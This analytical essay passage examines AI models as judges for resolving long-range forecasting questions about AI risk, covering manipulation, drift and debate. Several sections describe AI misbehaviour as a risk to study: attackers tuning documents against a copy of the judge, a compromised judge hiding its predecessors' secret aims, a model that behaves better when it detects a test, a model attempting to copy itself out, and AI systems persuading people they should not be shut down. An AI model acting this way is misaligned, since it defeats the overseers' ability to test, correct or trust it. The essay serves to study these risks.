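Hall's strongest argument is that an AI judge is harder to manipulate than a human one. The model owns no tokens and has no bet on the outcome, and nobody can issue a clarification halfway through. An attacker would have to plant false stories in the sources the model reads, or corrupt its training data long before the market existed. Hall recommends using many overlapping sources to make planting false stories harder, and trying AI judges on low-stakes markets first.

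He accepts that models make mistakes, but argues that traders can allow for a known model's tendencies. The model "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." Predictability may be enough for traders, but it isn't enough for anyone who wants to learn about the world from the price. Suppose the named model always resolves questions in line with a company's own safety reports. Traders would soon notice, and would price questions about that company's safeguards by guessing what the company would report. No trader would feel cheated, but a regulator reading the prices would learn nothing about the safeguards.

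Anyone can also test a fixed model in advance by giving it imaginary evidence and seeing how it rules. Before the bitcoin dispute of June 2026, for example, a trader could have asked such a judge what happens if a company sells in May and discloses the sale on June 1, and the organizers could have corrected the wording before people bet $60 million. Somebody still has to think of the awkward case to test, and the language models that Wen and colleagues tested were barely better than chance at predicting which markets would end in a dispute.

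An attacker who wants a yes verdict can also try thousands of versions of a document on a private copy of the judge, keep the one that works, and publish it where the judge will look. Nobody could do this to a human panel whose members were kept secret until the verdict.

Rehearsal causes another problem for questions about the past. If all the evidence about the dangers of 2025 is already public, a forecaster can run the named model today and report its answer. The forecast then contains only that answer, which the organizers could have obtained themselves for a few cents. A fixed judge is therefore useful mainly when important evidence, such as a company's internal logs, has yet to appear.

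Keeping a fixed judge available for long is also difficult. Recording a commercial model's name on a blockchain does not oblige its developer to keep running it, and developers regularly retire old models. A question that resolves in 2040 would need a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) are public, along with stored copies of the software that runs it. The model would also have to interpret documents from 2040 with no background knowledge of the years since its training.

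### A rule for choosing a future model

The remaining option is to choose the model later, when much better ones may exist. Ozzie Gooen, who researches forecasting at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, published *AI for Resolving Forecasting Questions: An Early Exploration* in January 2025. One version of the idea that has circulated online concerns advice about AI strategy. A person or an AI system recommends a strategy today, and in ten years the most trusted AI evaluator of the time grades it on a numerical scale. Meanwhile, forecasters predict the grade, and people can act on the predictions without waiting for it.

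One advantage of choosing a judge model that doesn't exist yet is that forecasters can't test it to learn its quirks. Their best approach is to work out what a careful and well-informed judge would conclude. This comes close to meeting the AI Forecasting Resolution Council's condition for its own evaluators, that forecasting the matter itself should be easier than forecasting the evaluator's opinions. But the rule for choosing the judge has to be clear enough to follow in ten years, when people will know which candidate favors their side.

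"The most trusted AI" is too vague a criterion, because people will trust different systems. Naming a benchmark is more precise, but by 2036 every leading model may get full marks on it, or developers may have trained their models to do well on it. A more robust rule would describe how to make a new test when the time comes. For example, organizers could write 500 questions whose answers became known only after the candidates' training ended, include counterfactuals from simulated worlds, and appoint whichever candidate makes the fewest errors. This selects for skill on questions with known answers, since no one can measure skill on unverifiable ones.

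The rule also has to cover the software around the model, which gives it search tools, divides the work into steps and combines the results. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Metaculus found that such software was worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. If the rule covers only the model, two groups could follow it, choose the same model and still end up with judges of quite different ability.

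The organizers must also decide what evidence the judge may use. If it can search the open web, anyone can plant material for it to find, and it may read the forecasts it is supposed to resolve. An archive that the organizers seal today is safer but lacks the later discoveries that were the reason for waiting. A compromise is to seal the existing evidence now and admit later documents only if two independent sources confirm them. An AI judge might also be able to use confidential records. Gooen wrote in 2024 about using language models for structured transparency, which means letting others learn something specific from private information without seeing all of it. For example, an AI judge might read a company's incident logs and pass on only its verdict, which the company may find easier to accept than a visit from five experts.

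Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the rule must specify how many times to run the judge and how to combine the answers. Suppose the chosen model answers yes in 60% of its runs. A single run gives a yes verdict 60% of the time, a majority vote over 21 runs about 83%, and a majority vote over 101 runs about 98%. More runs make the verdict more predictable but no more likely to be correct, and the verdict doesn't show how closely the answers were split. Organizers could instead record the share of yes answers, here 60%. Readers would then have to remember that the forecasts predict a share, which LEAP's readers found hard.

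Finally, the rule needs a provision for the case where no model is good enough. Voiding the question if no model passes some threshold by a certain date can bias the forecasts, because whether a trustworthy judge ever exists may depend on what people are forecasting. Suppose a safety strategy has a 50% chance of being sound, and trustworthy AI judges have an 80% chance of existing by the deadline if it is sound and a 40% chance if it is not. Forecasters who are paid only if a judge exists should then report a 67% chance that the strategy is sound, because the question is more likely to be voided if the strategy is unsound. This is a milder form of the problem with betting on extinction. Naming a fallback judge, such as a human panel, removes most of this bias.

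### Biases that researchers can measure without an answer key

Asking a judge the same question twice can reveal some faults even if nobody knows the right answer. Two of the Gemini agents that resolved the 1,499 questions had identical prompts, but they disagreed on 70 questions (4.7%). The third had a different prompt and disagreed with each of the others on 100 to 102 questions (about 6.7%). So even on questions selected for clear answers, randomness alone changed some verdicts, and rewording the instructions changed more.

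The order in which material is presented can also affect a model's judgment. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues showed several language models two similar answers to the same question, asked which was better, and then swapped the order. GPT-4 stuck to its choice in 65% of cases, and an early version of Claude in only 24%. Those models are long out of date and the answers were deliberately close in quality, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. But a judge of past risk would also face close calls. With a model, a simple remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and treat a reversal as a tie. This would work less well with a human judge, who would remember the first comparison.

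The same study found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time on which of two chatbot answers was better, about as often as the people agreed with one another. Agreement with experts is the usual substitute when no answer key exists. It is a reasonable test of whether an AI system could stand in for an expert panel, but it cannot show that the panel is right. If experts share a mistaken belief about some safeguard, an AI judge that repeats the mistake will score higher than one that avoids it.

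Models also tend to favor their own writing. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good, and that this preference grew stronger as a model got better at recognizing its own text. A future model judging a strategy written by an AI system may have a similar bias, since it may descend from that system and share its style. Organizers can have a different model rewrite all the strategies in one plain style before the judge sees them. This would hide the original style, but the judge could still favor the kinds of arguments it would have made itself.

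Organizers could also check an AI judge by asking for the same judgment in many forms, which would be hard to do with human experts. They could adapt Tetlock and Lebow's experiment on the Cuban missile crisis, using thousands of fresh copies of a model. Some copies would estimate the chance that 2025 could have ended in catastrophe, others would estimate the chance that it could not have, and a third group would see a list of specific disasters before answering. A model that passed all these tests would be consistent but could still be wrong.

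### Debate before a weaker judge

A future AI system might understand a question much better than the people who rely on its verdict. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a solution in 2018. Two copies of a strong AI system argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, which may be a person or a less capable model. Each side sees the other's statements and can attack them. Training rewards the side that the judge picks as the winner. The three researchers hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one, which would give the honest side the advantage even if the judge could not have found the answer alone.

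If debate were used to resolve forecasting questions, it would replace the briefing that organizers prepare for an expert panel. For example, one AI system would argue that a safeguard prevented an attack, another that it made no difference, and the panel would rule. The panel would then depend less on whoever selected the reading material.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, while the judges saw only the debate. Language model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without any help, and human judges did so 88% of the time, compared with 60%. A larger study that year by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, as with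 mathematics problems, the results were mixed.

In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19, with judges who already held strong opinions. People judged the claims more accurately after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides than after consulting one. This is closer to how a panel on AI risk would work, since its members would also arrive with opinions. However, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that AI agents in an oracle may become less accurate overall if they debate one another, and that AI systems are much worse than people at detecting errors in other models' work.

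All of these experiments used questions with known answers so that the researchers could score the judges. In the story experiments, the honest debater could often win by quoting the decisive sentence, but there may be no such sentence for a counterfactual question. The debaters can point to useful evidence, such as a hospital's weak defenses or a criminal group's past behavior, but the judge still has to decide how much each fact matters. Lee and colleagues found that models given a relevant fact revised their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount, and it is not clear that more argument would correct this.

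Debate can also mislead about rare events, because it gives both sides equal time. If 1% of cases are real near-catastrophes, then in 99 of every 100 debates a skilled debater will argue for a near-catastrophe that didn't happen. If the honest side wins equally often whichever answer is true, it must win more than 99% of debates before a yes verdict is more likely to be right than wrong. In the story experiments, judges sided with the honest debater far less often than that. Organizers can help by telling the judge how rare such events are, if they know, and by allowing a verdict that the evidence is insufficient, since neither debater has a reason to argue for it.

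### Whether several models are several opinions

Using models from different companies may be an easy way to assemble a diverse panel, and the resolution system of Bosse and colleagues offers some support for this. When its three Gemini agents disagreed but had a majority answer, Claude sided with the majority in 74% of cases and overrode it in the rest. But the system consulted Claude only when the Gemini agents disagreed, so if all three accepted the same faulty search result, their wrong answer was accepted without a check by another model.

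Using every model for every question would fix that gap, but different models also make the same mistakes. They learn from much of the same text, and when they search for evidence they find many of the same pages. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of many language models on multiple-choice tests. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, as did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that better judges may also be less independent.

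The formula for human panels also applies to AI judges. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.7, three models would be equivalent to 1.25 independent judges, and adding more models would never raise that figure above 1.43. The true correlation on unverifiable questions is unknown, but a unanimous vote of ten AI systems could easily be little more reliable than the opinion of one.

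As with human panels, giving the models different evidence would help. For example, one might get only a company's internal records and another only police reports about criminal groups. Human experts also add variety, since they have conversations and experiences that no training data contain. But they have read many of the papers that the models learned from, and they increasingly ask the models what to think. A panel that wants independent human verdicts should therefore collect them before its members see any AI system's verdict.

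## How judges' standards and values change over time

The judges in the earlier examples had fixed error rates, but a judge who will not rule until 2040 could change before then. Drift is a change in a judge's standards or values that alters verdicts without any change in the facts. Forecasters have to predict drift as well as the facts, and anyone who reads the eventual verdict has to work out how much drift affected it.

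### Four ways a verdict can change

If one panel rules in 2030 that an AI company's safeguards in 2025 were adequate, and another rules in 2040 that they were not, the disagreement could have several causes. The second panel may have read incident logs that the company had kept secret. It may use "adequate" in a stricter sense, just as few people would now call a car without seat belts adequately safe. It may care about harms that the first panel ignored, such as harm to AI systems themselves. It may also be biased because a company that sells a rival safeguard funded the panelists' research during the intervening decade.

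Only the incident logs clearly improve the later verdict. If the meaning of "adequate" has changed, the panel has answered a different question from the one forecasters had in mind. If the panel's values have changed, people will disagree about whether the change is an improvement. A verdict that a company has paid for is poor evidence even if it is right, because the panel would have given the same verdict had it been wrong.

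These causes can overlap. For instance, good evidence that AI systems suffer would be a new fact, and it would also change what many people care about and what they mean by "harm".

### Changing definitions and changing panels

The meaning of "AGI" has already changed several times. OpenAI's test was first based on the work a system could do, then reportedly on profits, and then on a panel's ruling. A 2022 prediction of when the company would reach AGI could therefore be right under one test and wrong under another.

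LEAP's AGI question compares AI with professionals as they performed in 2025, so that the standard doesn't rise as AI tools make professionals more productive. But panelists in 2050 will need to know how well a good lawyer or engineer worked in 2025, and few people may remember. Somebody could save samples of professional work now, and record how long each took, so that later panelists can compare AI's work with them.

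Even over nine months, it is hard to tell why a panel's answers have changed. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at 8 and agriculture is at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Changes in membership can't explain the increase, because these averages include only people who answered both times. The most likely explanation is that panelists learned from nine months of AI progress, but some may also have started to read the label "technology of the century" more loosely. Asking them each time to rate something that has not changed, such as the railways, would help to distinguish learning from a shift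 in how they use the scale.

A panel's membership will also change over decades. For example, a panel of 100 people might start with 45 who think AGI exists. Thirty members leave, 20 of them skeptics who are tired of monthly surveys about AI. The organizers recruit 30 replacements from a field that attracts believers, and 20 of the newcomers think AGI exists. Now 55 members think so, and the majority has switched even though nobody changed their mind. Organizers can check for this by reporting the votes of long-standing members separately, but those members are also a selected group, since they are the ones who stayed.

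### New versions of an AI judge

AI models change faster than panels do, sometimes without a change of name. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks, some for the worse. Part of any such difference is random. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that the 2023 study also tested unchanged versions twice, and their answers differed between runs at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

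Later cases show larger changes. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT-5 responds to users with delusional ideas and compared their October 2025 results with another group's from August. The model showed about ten times as much harmful behavior, such as flattery, as helpful behavior in August, and roughly the reverse in October. The comparison covered only 14 opening prompts, but both groups used the same model name, which the provider can redirect to a new version at any time.

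Naming a dated version of an AI judge should keep the judge from changing, but it may not always work. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o as the evaluator. In May 2026 the evaluator had a strong effect in all eight runs, and in June it had none in any of them. The researchers checked that they had used the same procedure and version, and concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. This is a single case, and an effect of exactly zero in every June run might also be due to a fault they missed.

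A new judge may disagree with an old one without knowing more. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares the scores that old and new versions of three open models gave the same research proposals. The new version of Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, and the new Gemma was perhaps slightly stricter. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it still wrote specific comments about each one.

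For Qwen and Gemma, Zhang and Yang then gave both versions the same facts about each proposal. This hardly narrowed the gap between their scores, and the results rule out an effect of 0.14 standard deviations or more. If the disagreement had come from differences in knowledge, the shared facts should have brought the scores together. The two versions could still have differed in background knowledge that the fact sheets did not cover, but most of the change seems to have been in how they judged.

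How the organizers should respond to a new judge depends on how its scores differ from the old judge's. If the new judge is more lenient about everything, they can convert old scores to the new scale. If it ranks cases in a different order, no conversion will work, and the new judge has to score the old cases too. If it gives nearly everything the same score, as Mistral did, they shouldn't use it. A change in the average score does not show which of these has happened.

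*The Moving Target* found that scores on trust-related tests also shifted between successive generations of four open model lines. It recommends treating each score as specific to one version at one date. For a forecasting question, a good record for "Gemma" or "Qwen" in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the model that will have that name in 2036.

### Principles that developers rewrite

Developers also revise their decisions about what values their models should have. OpenAI publishes its decisions in a document called the Model Spec. An earlier revision, described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, emphasized intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.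 *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, compares the two texts and finds the new one similar in philosophy and practice, with the same absolute limits. But some changes could matter for a judge. The new text drops a section on loving humanity and lets users override a principle about controlling side effects that previously had the highest level of protection, although the second change may make little practical difference. OpenAI also says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report.

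If a question names "OpenAI's best model in 2036" as its judge, forecasters have to predict the effect of principles that nobody has written yet. OpenAI would write those principles, and it may also have an interest in the answer, for instance if the question is whether its models were dangerous in 2026.

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave a range of models a standard questionnaire about moral values. The models differed from one another and from a representative sample of people, and the more capable ones differed more. If that pattern continues, a rule that picks the most capable model as judge will tend to pick one with unusual values.

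An apparent change in a model's values may really be a change in how it responds to wording. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten leading models about twenty moral dilemmas. A consistent judge who approves of an action should say yes to "do you approve?" and no to "do you oppose?". All the models had some bias toward a particular word, a position on the page or an affirmative verdict. The usual check, reversing the question and comparing the answers, did not detect the bias in some of the newest models. The models were easier to interpret when they stated a decision in their own words and a second model classified it. Classifiers from two companies agreed in 99.3% of cases.

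Somebody could also change a model's values on purpose, or by accident while training it for another task. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice that was partly harmful, then asked them questions such as whether they would accept more resources than a task needed. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, one model declined such offers 30 percentage points less often than a copy trained on correct advice, but only when Kaplan turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning on, which is the model's normal setting, the two copies gave equally good answers, so an organizer who tested only that setting would have missed the problem.

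### When danger makes the judge unreliable

The most serious problem arises when whatever makes the true answer yes would also corrupt the judge. Suppose an AI system will rule in 2040 on whether the AI systems of 2030 were secretly pursuing their own aims. If they were, their developers' training methods had failed without anyone noticing. The judge may have been trained with the same methods or on text those systems wrote, so it might share their aims and have a reason to answer no.

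Let the probability of danger be 10%, and let the judge have a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The probability of a yes verdict is then 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 18%. Now suppose that in some of the dangerous worlds the judge is compromised and always says no. The false-alarm rate stays the same, because it concerns the safe worlds, but the hit rate falls:

| Dangerous worlds with a compromised judge | Hit rate | Probability of a yes verdict | Probability of danger after a no verdict |
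|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 18% | 1.2% |
| Half | 45% | 13.5% | 6.4% |
| Eight in nine | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All | 0% | 9% | 11% |

With an honest judge, a verdict of no reduces the probability of danger from 10% to 1.2%. If half the judges in the dangerous worlds are compromised, the same verdict reduces it only to 6.4%. When the hit rate has fallen to 10%, it equals the false-alarm rate, and the judge says yes 10% of the time whatever the probability of danger is. If the hit rate falls further, a yes verdict becomes less likely as danger becomes more likely. For example, if every judge in a dangerous world says no, raising the probability of danger from 10% to 50% lowers the probability of a yes verdict from 9% to 5%.

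Forecasters who expect the hit rate to fall will lower their forecasts, and readers may take the lower number to mean a lower risk. For example, a reader who sees a forecast of 13.5% and believes the hit rate is still 90% will calculate a risk of (13.5 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 4.4%, when the forecasters believe the risk is 10%.

Testing the judge beforehand offers only partial protection. A compromised judge could answer every test question correctly and lie only about the question it aims to influence. Models can often detect tests, and a model that behaves better when it detects one will look more reliable than it is. Kaplan notes that such a model can defeat any test whose questions it can recognize, however capable the grader is. Drawing the questions unpredictably from real use may help, but Kaplan did not test this against a model that deliberately hides its behavior.

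The correlation might also run the other way. Dangers in 2030 could frighten people into spending far more on making AI trustworthy, so that the judges of 2040 would be better in those worlds than in the safe ones. This is more plausible for dangers that people notice, such as an accident, than for hidden aims, and questions about hidden aims are the ones that most need a different kind of judge.

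A human panel could judge instead, but its members may rely on AI advice by then. Suppose the panel would have a 90% hit rate on its own, the AI is compromised in half the dangerous worlds, and the panelists follow its advice 60% of the time. Their hit rate is then 0.4 × 90%, or 36%, in the worlds where the AI is compromised, and 63% over all dangerous worlds. That is better than the AI judge's 45%, but much worse than the panel's 90% without AI advice.

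### Beliefs that pass between people and AI

Human and AI judges may go wrong together just by learning from each other, even if the AI system isn't compromised. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, using a mathematical model in which many people and one AI system try to estimate the same number. Each person keeps making independent measurements, which contain random errors. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and tells them the result. People then treat this result as new, independent information, although it includes their own earlier beliefs. They become more confident, the AI learns from their greater confidence, and the cycle repeats.

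The outcome depends on how much the people and the AI trust each other. Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, *λ*₁ the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and *λ*₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. If

(*N* − 1)·*λ*₁·*λ*₂ > 1,

the group is certain not to settle on the true value, even though its members never stop collecting good evidence. Otherwise it reaches the truth in the end. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause the failure. However, people may give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger, and fact-checking also works against the feedback.

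Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with a language model. The simulated people started with varied opinions on four controversial topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and consulted an AI authority that had access to everyone's opinions. On all four topics, their opinions ended up close to one extreme. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work with opinions expressed in ordinary language, but language models instructed to consult and trust an authority may be much more compliant than people.

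The evidence from real users is mixed. In about 840,000 conversations with ChatGPT, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages began to fall faster after new versions appeared. But over the whole period, variety on those subjects fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. The most active individual users showed declines on all six measures after new versions, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and are not certain why the drops occurred.

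A human panel and an AI judge in 2040 could agree because each has absorbed the other's mistakes. Organizers could reduce but not eliminate this risk by having the panelists write their verdict before consulting any AI system, because the panelists may already have spent years reading and discussing AI-written text.

### Does a later judgment make an answer right?

So far, a later verdict has counted as evidence about an answer that exists independently of it. Some philosophers connect truth and judgment more closely. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed that true beliefs are those that people would accept "at the end of inquiry" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth*, 2019). In *Truth and the end of inquiry*, Misak (2004) defends a version in which truth is what people would agree on if they took inquiry as far as it could go.

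One objection, which Peirce discussed, concerns facts that have left no trace, such as the contents of lost ancient books. Suppose an AI model tried to copy itself to another computer in 2025, and the only log was erased before anyone read it. Research may never recover what happened, yet it still seems true that the model tried, whether or not a log survived. Peirce replied that nobody can know in advance that a question would stay unanswered however long people investigated. That is a reasonable warning against giving up, but it does not explain what makes the answer true if the traces really are gone.

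Forecasters don't have to settle this dispute. A panel that meets for three hours in 2040 is far from the end of inquiry, so even a follower of Peirce should treat its verdict on a factual question as fallible evidence.

A verdict can make an answer right if people have agreed to let the verdict decide it. Under the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, the panel's ruling would have determined what the two companies owed each other, whether or not anyone else would have called the system AGI. Forecasters can also agree that "transformed the economy" will mean whatever a panel says it means. They then have a definite answer to predict, but they are predicting how the panel will use the phrase.

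Moral questions are harder. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth suggested that calling an act right means an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer would know all the relevant facts and be impartial and consistent, but otherwise be a normal human being. On this view the observer's judgment settles a moral question. Because the observer is imaginary, organizers who want an actual verdict have to appoint real people or a real AI system, and then ask whether their values have moved closer to the ideal or further away.

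Judges have no neutral way to tell whether a change in their values is moral progress. Suppose most people in 2025 think humans should always be able to shut AI systems down, and the judges of 2040 think this was a serious wrong. The judges may have understood something about AI systems that people in 2025 missed, as later generations did about slavery. Or AI systems that would prefer not to be shut down may have talked them into this view. In both cases, the judges will sincerely report moral progress. Any standard used to check their values has to come from some other judge, such as the people of 2025, whose own values are in question.

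How the change came about sometimes provides further evidence. It is a good sign if people changed their minds after open argument in which opponents could reply, and a bad sign if those who benefited from the change controlled what people read. It also helps to ask whether earlier judges would have accepted the reasons for the change if they had heard them. These tests do not fully solve the problem, because deciding which ways of changing someone's mind are legitimate is also a value judgment.

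According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 Model Spec encourages OpenAI's models to consider what users might want after more thought, and to help them think. But a model should not treat its prediction of a user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made. A government that used forecasts of society's moral views in 2040 to override people's current views would make the same mistake on a larger scale. The forecasts would be more useful as a reason to start the debate early.

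### What the remedies cost

Organizers can keep an AI judge's standards and values from changing by storing the model themselves and using the same one throughout. They then have to maintain old software, and they miss any improvement in judgment since the model was made. The stored model may also be one of the models in question, as when a model stored in 2025 judges whether the AI models of 2025 had hidden aims.

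A later judge can use better methods and understand later documents, but organizers won't know how far its values have changed. They can learn something about the change by keeping the old judge as well. Suppose the 2025 model estimates a past risk at 1% using the evidence from 2025, and at 4% after reading everything published since. A 2040 model given all the same evidence estimates it at 6%. Three percentage points of the increase come from new evidence and two from the change of judge, although those two could reflect either greater skill or different standards. The extra runs cost little money, but somebody has to maintain both systems and prepare documents that the old one can understand.

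Organizers can also ask one judge to compare two years instead of rating each year separately. As Kaplan points out about tests of AI models, a judge's constant biases cancel in a comparison. A judge who overestimates every risk by the same amount will still be right about which of two years was more dangerous. However, the comparison doesn't show how dangerous either year was, and the biases cancel only if they are equally strong for both years, which they may not be if the judge has a stake in one of them.

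Anchor questions are old questions with known answers that organizers put to every new judge. Because the answers are fixed, a change in the results means the judge has changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, used this idea to find out why an AI product's scores had fallen. Human graders scored a fixed set of examples once, and the AI judge rescored them repeatedly while scoring the product's new output. A fall only in the scores for new output suggested that the product had got worse, while a shift in the anchor scores suggested that the judge had changed. When Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary statistical test after every new result, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

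Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 answers to anchor questions are enough to tell which kind of change has occurred. If an expert needed 13 minutes to establish each known answer, as in FutureSearch's study, preparing 200 anchors would take about 43 hours. Detecting small changes in error rates takes many more. Even with 200 cases whose true answer is no, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10% would have only about an even chance of being statistically significant. A judge that rules once a decade needs a check only before each ruling, but AI judges that businesses use continuously need more checking. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), people recheck about 300 items every week.

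The anchors have to resemble the real questions. Zhang and Yang's Mistral judge failed on research proposals but could still tell good code from bad. Anchors can also exaggerate a change, since Gemma's shift was almost three times as large on the constructed anchors as on ordinary proposals. Organizers must keep the anchors secret, or the answers will end up in a later model's training data. Moral questions have no known answers, but organizers can record how today's judges rule on a set of cases and see whether later judges rule differently. This reveals a change in values but not whether the change is an improvement.

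Collecting verdicts at several dates, such as 2030, 2035 and 2040, reveals drift in judges' standards and values. If the verdict changes when little new evidence has appeared, the judges have probably changed. The first judges will also have had fewer years of AI advice, and their verdict lets organizers pay forecasters sooner. Three verdicts cost about three times as much as one, and organizers must say in advance what each will be used for, or people will later cite whichever they prefer. The later judges will probably know the earlier verdicts and may be reluctant to contradict them. Keeping the earlier verdicts secret would prevent this, but organizers then could not pay forecasters early.

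Finally, judges can rule separately on facts and values. Suppose a panel concludes that withholding an AI model prevented an average of 0.2 hospital attacks a year and cost the public $50 million a year in lost benefits. If people in 2025 would have paid $400 million to prevent an attack, the decision was worth $80 million a year to them, more than it cost, and was right. If the judges of 2040 would pay only $200 million, it was worth $40 million and was a mistake. A single verdict of "mistake" would hide that the two generations may disagree only about the value of preventing an attack. With separate rulings, readers can apply their own values to the panel's estimates. But the panel has more work, forecasters have to predict several numbers instead of one, and some words, such as "harm", will still mix facts and values.
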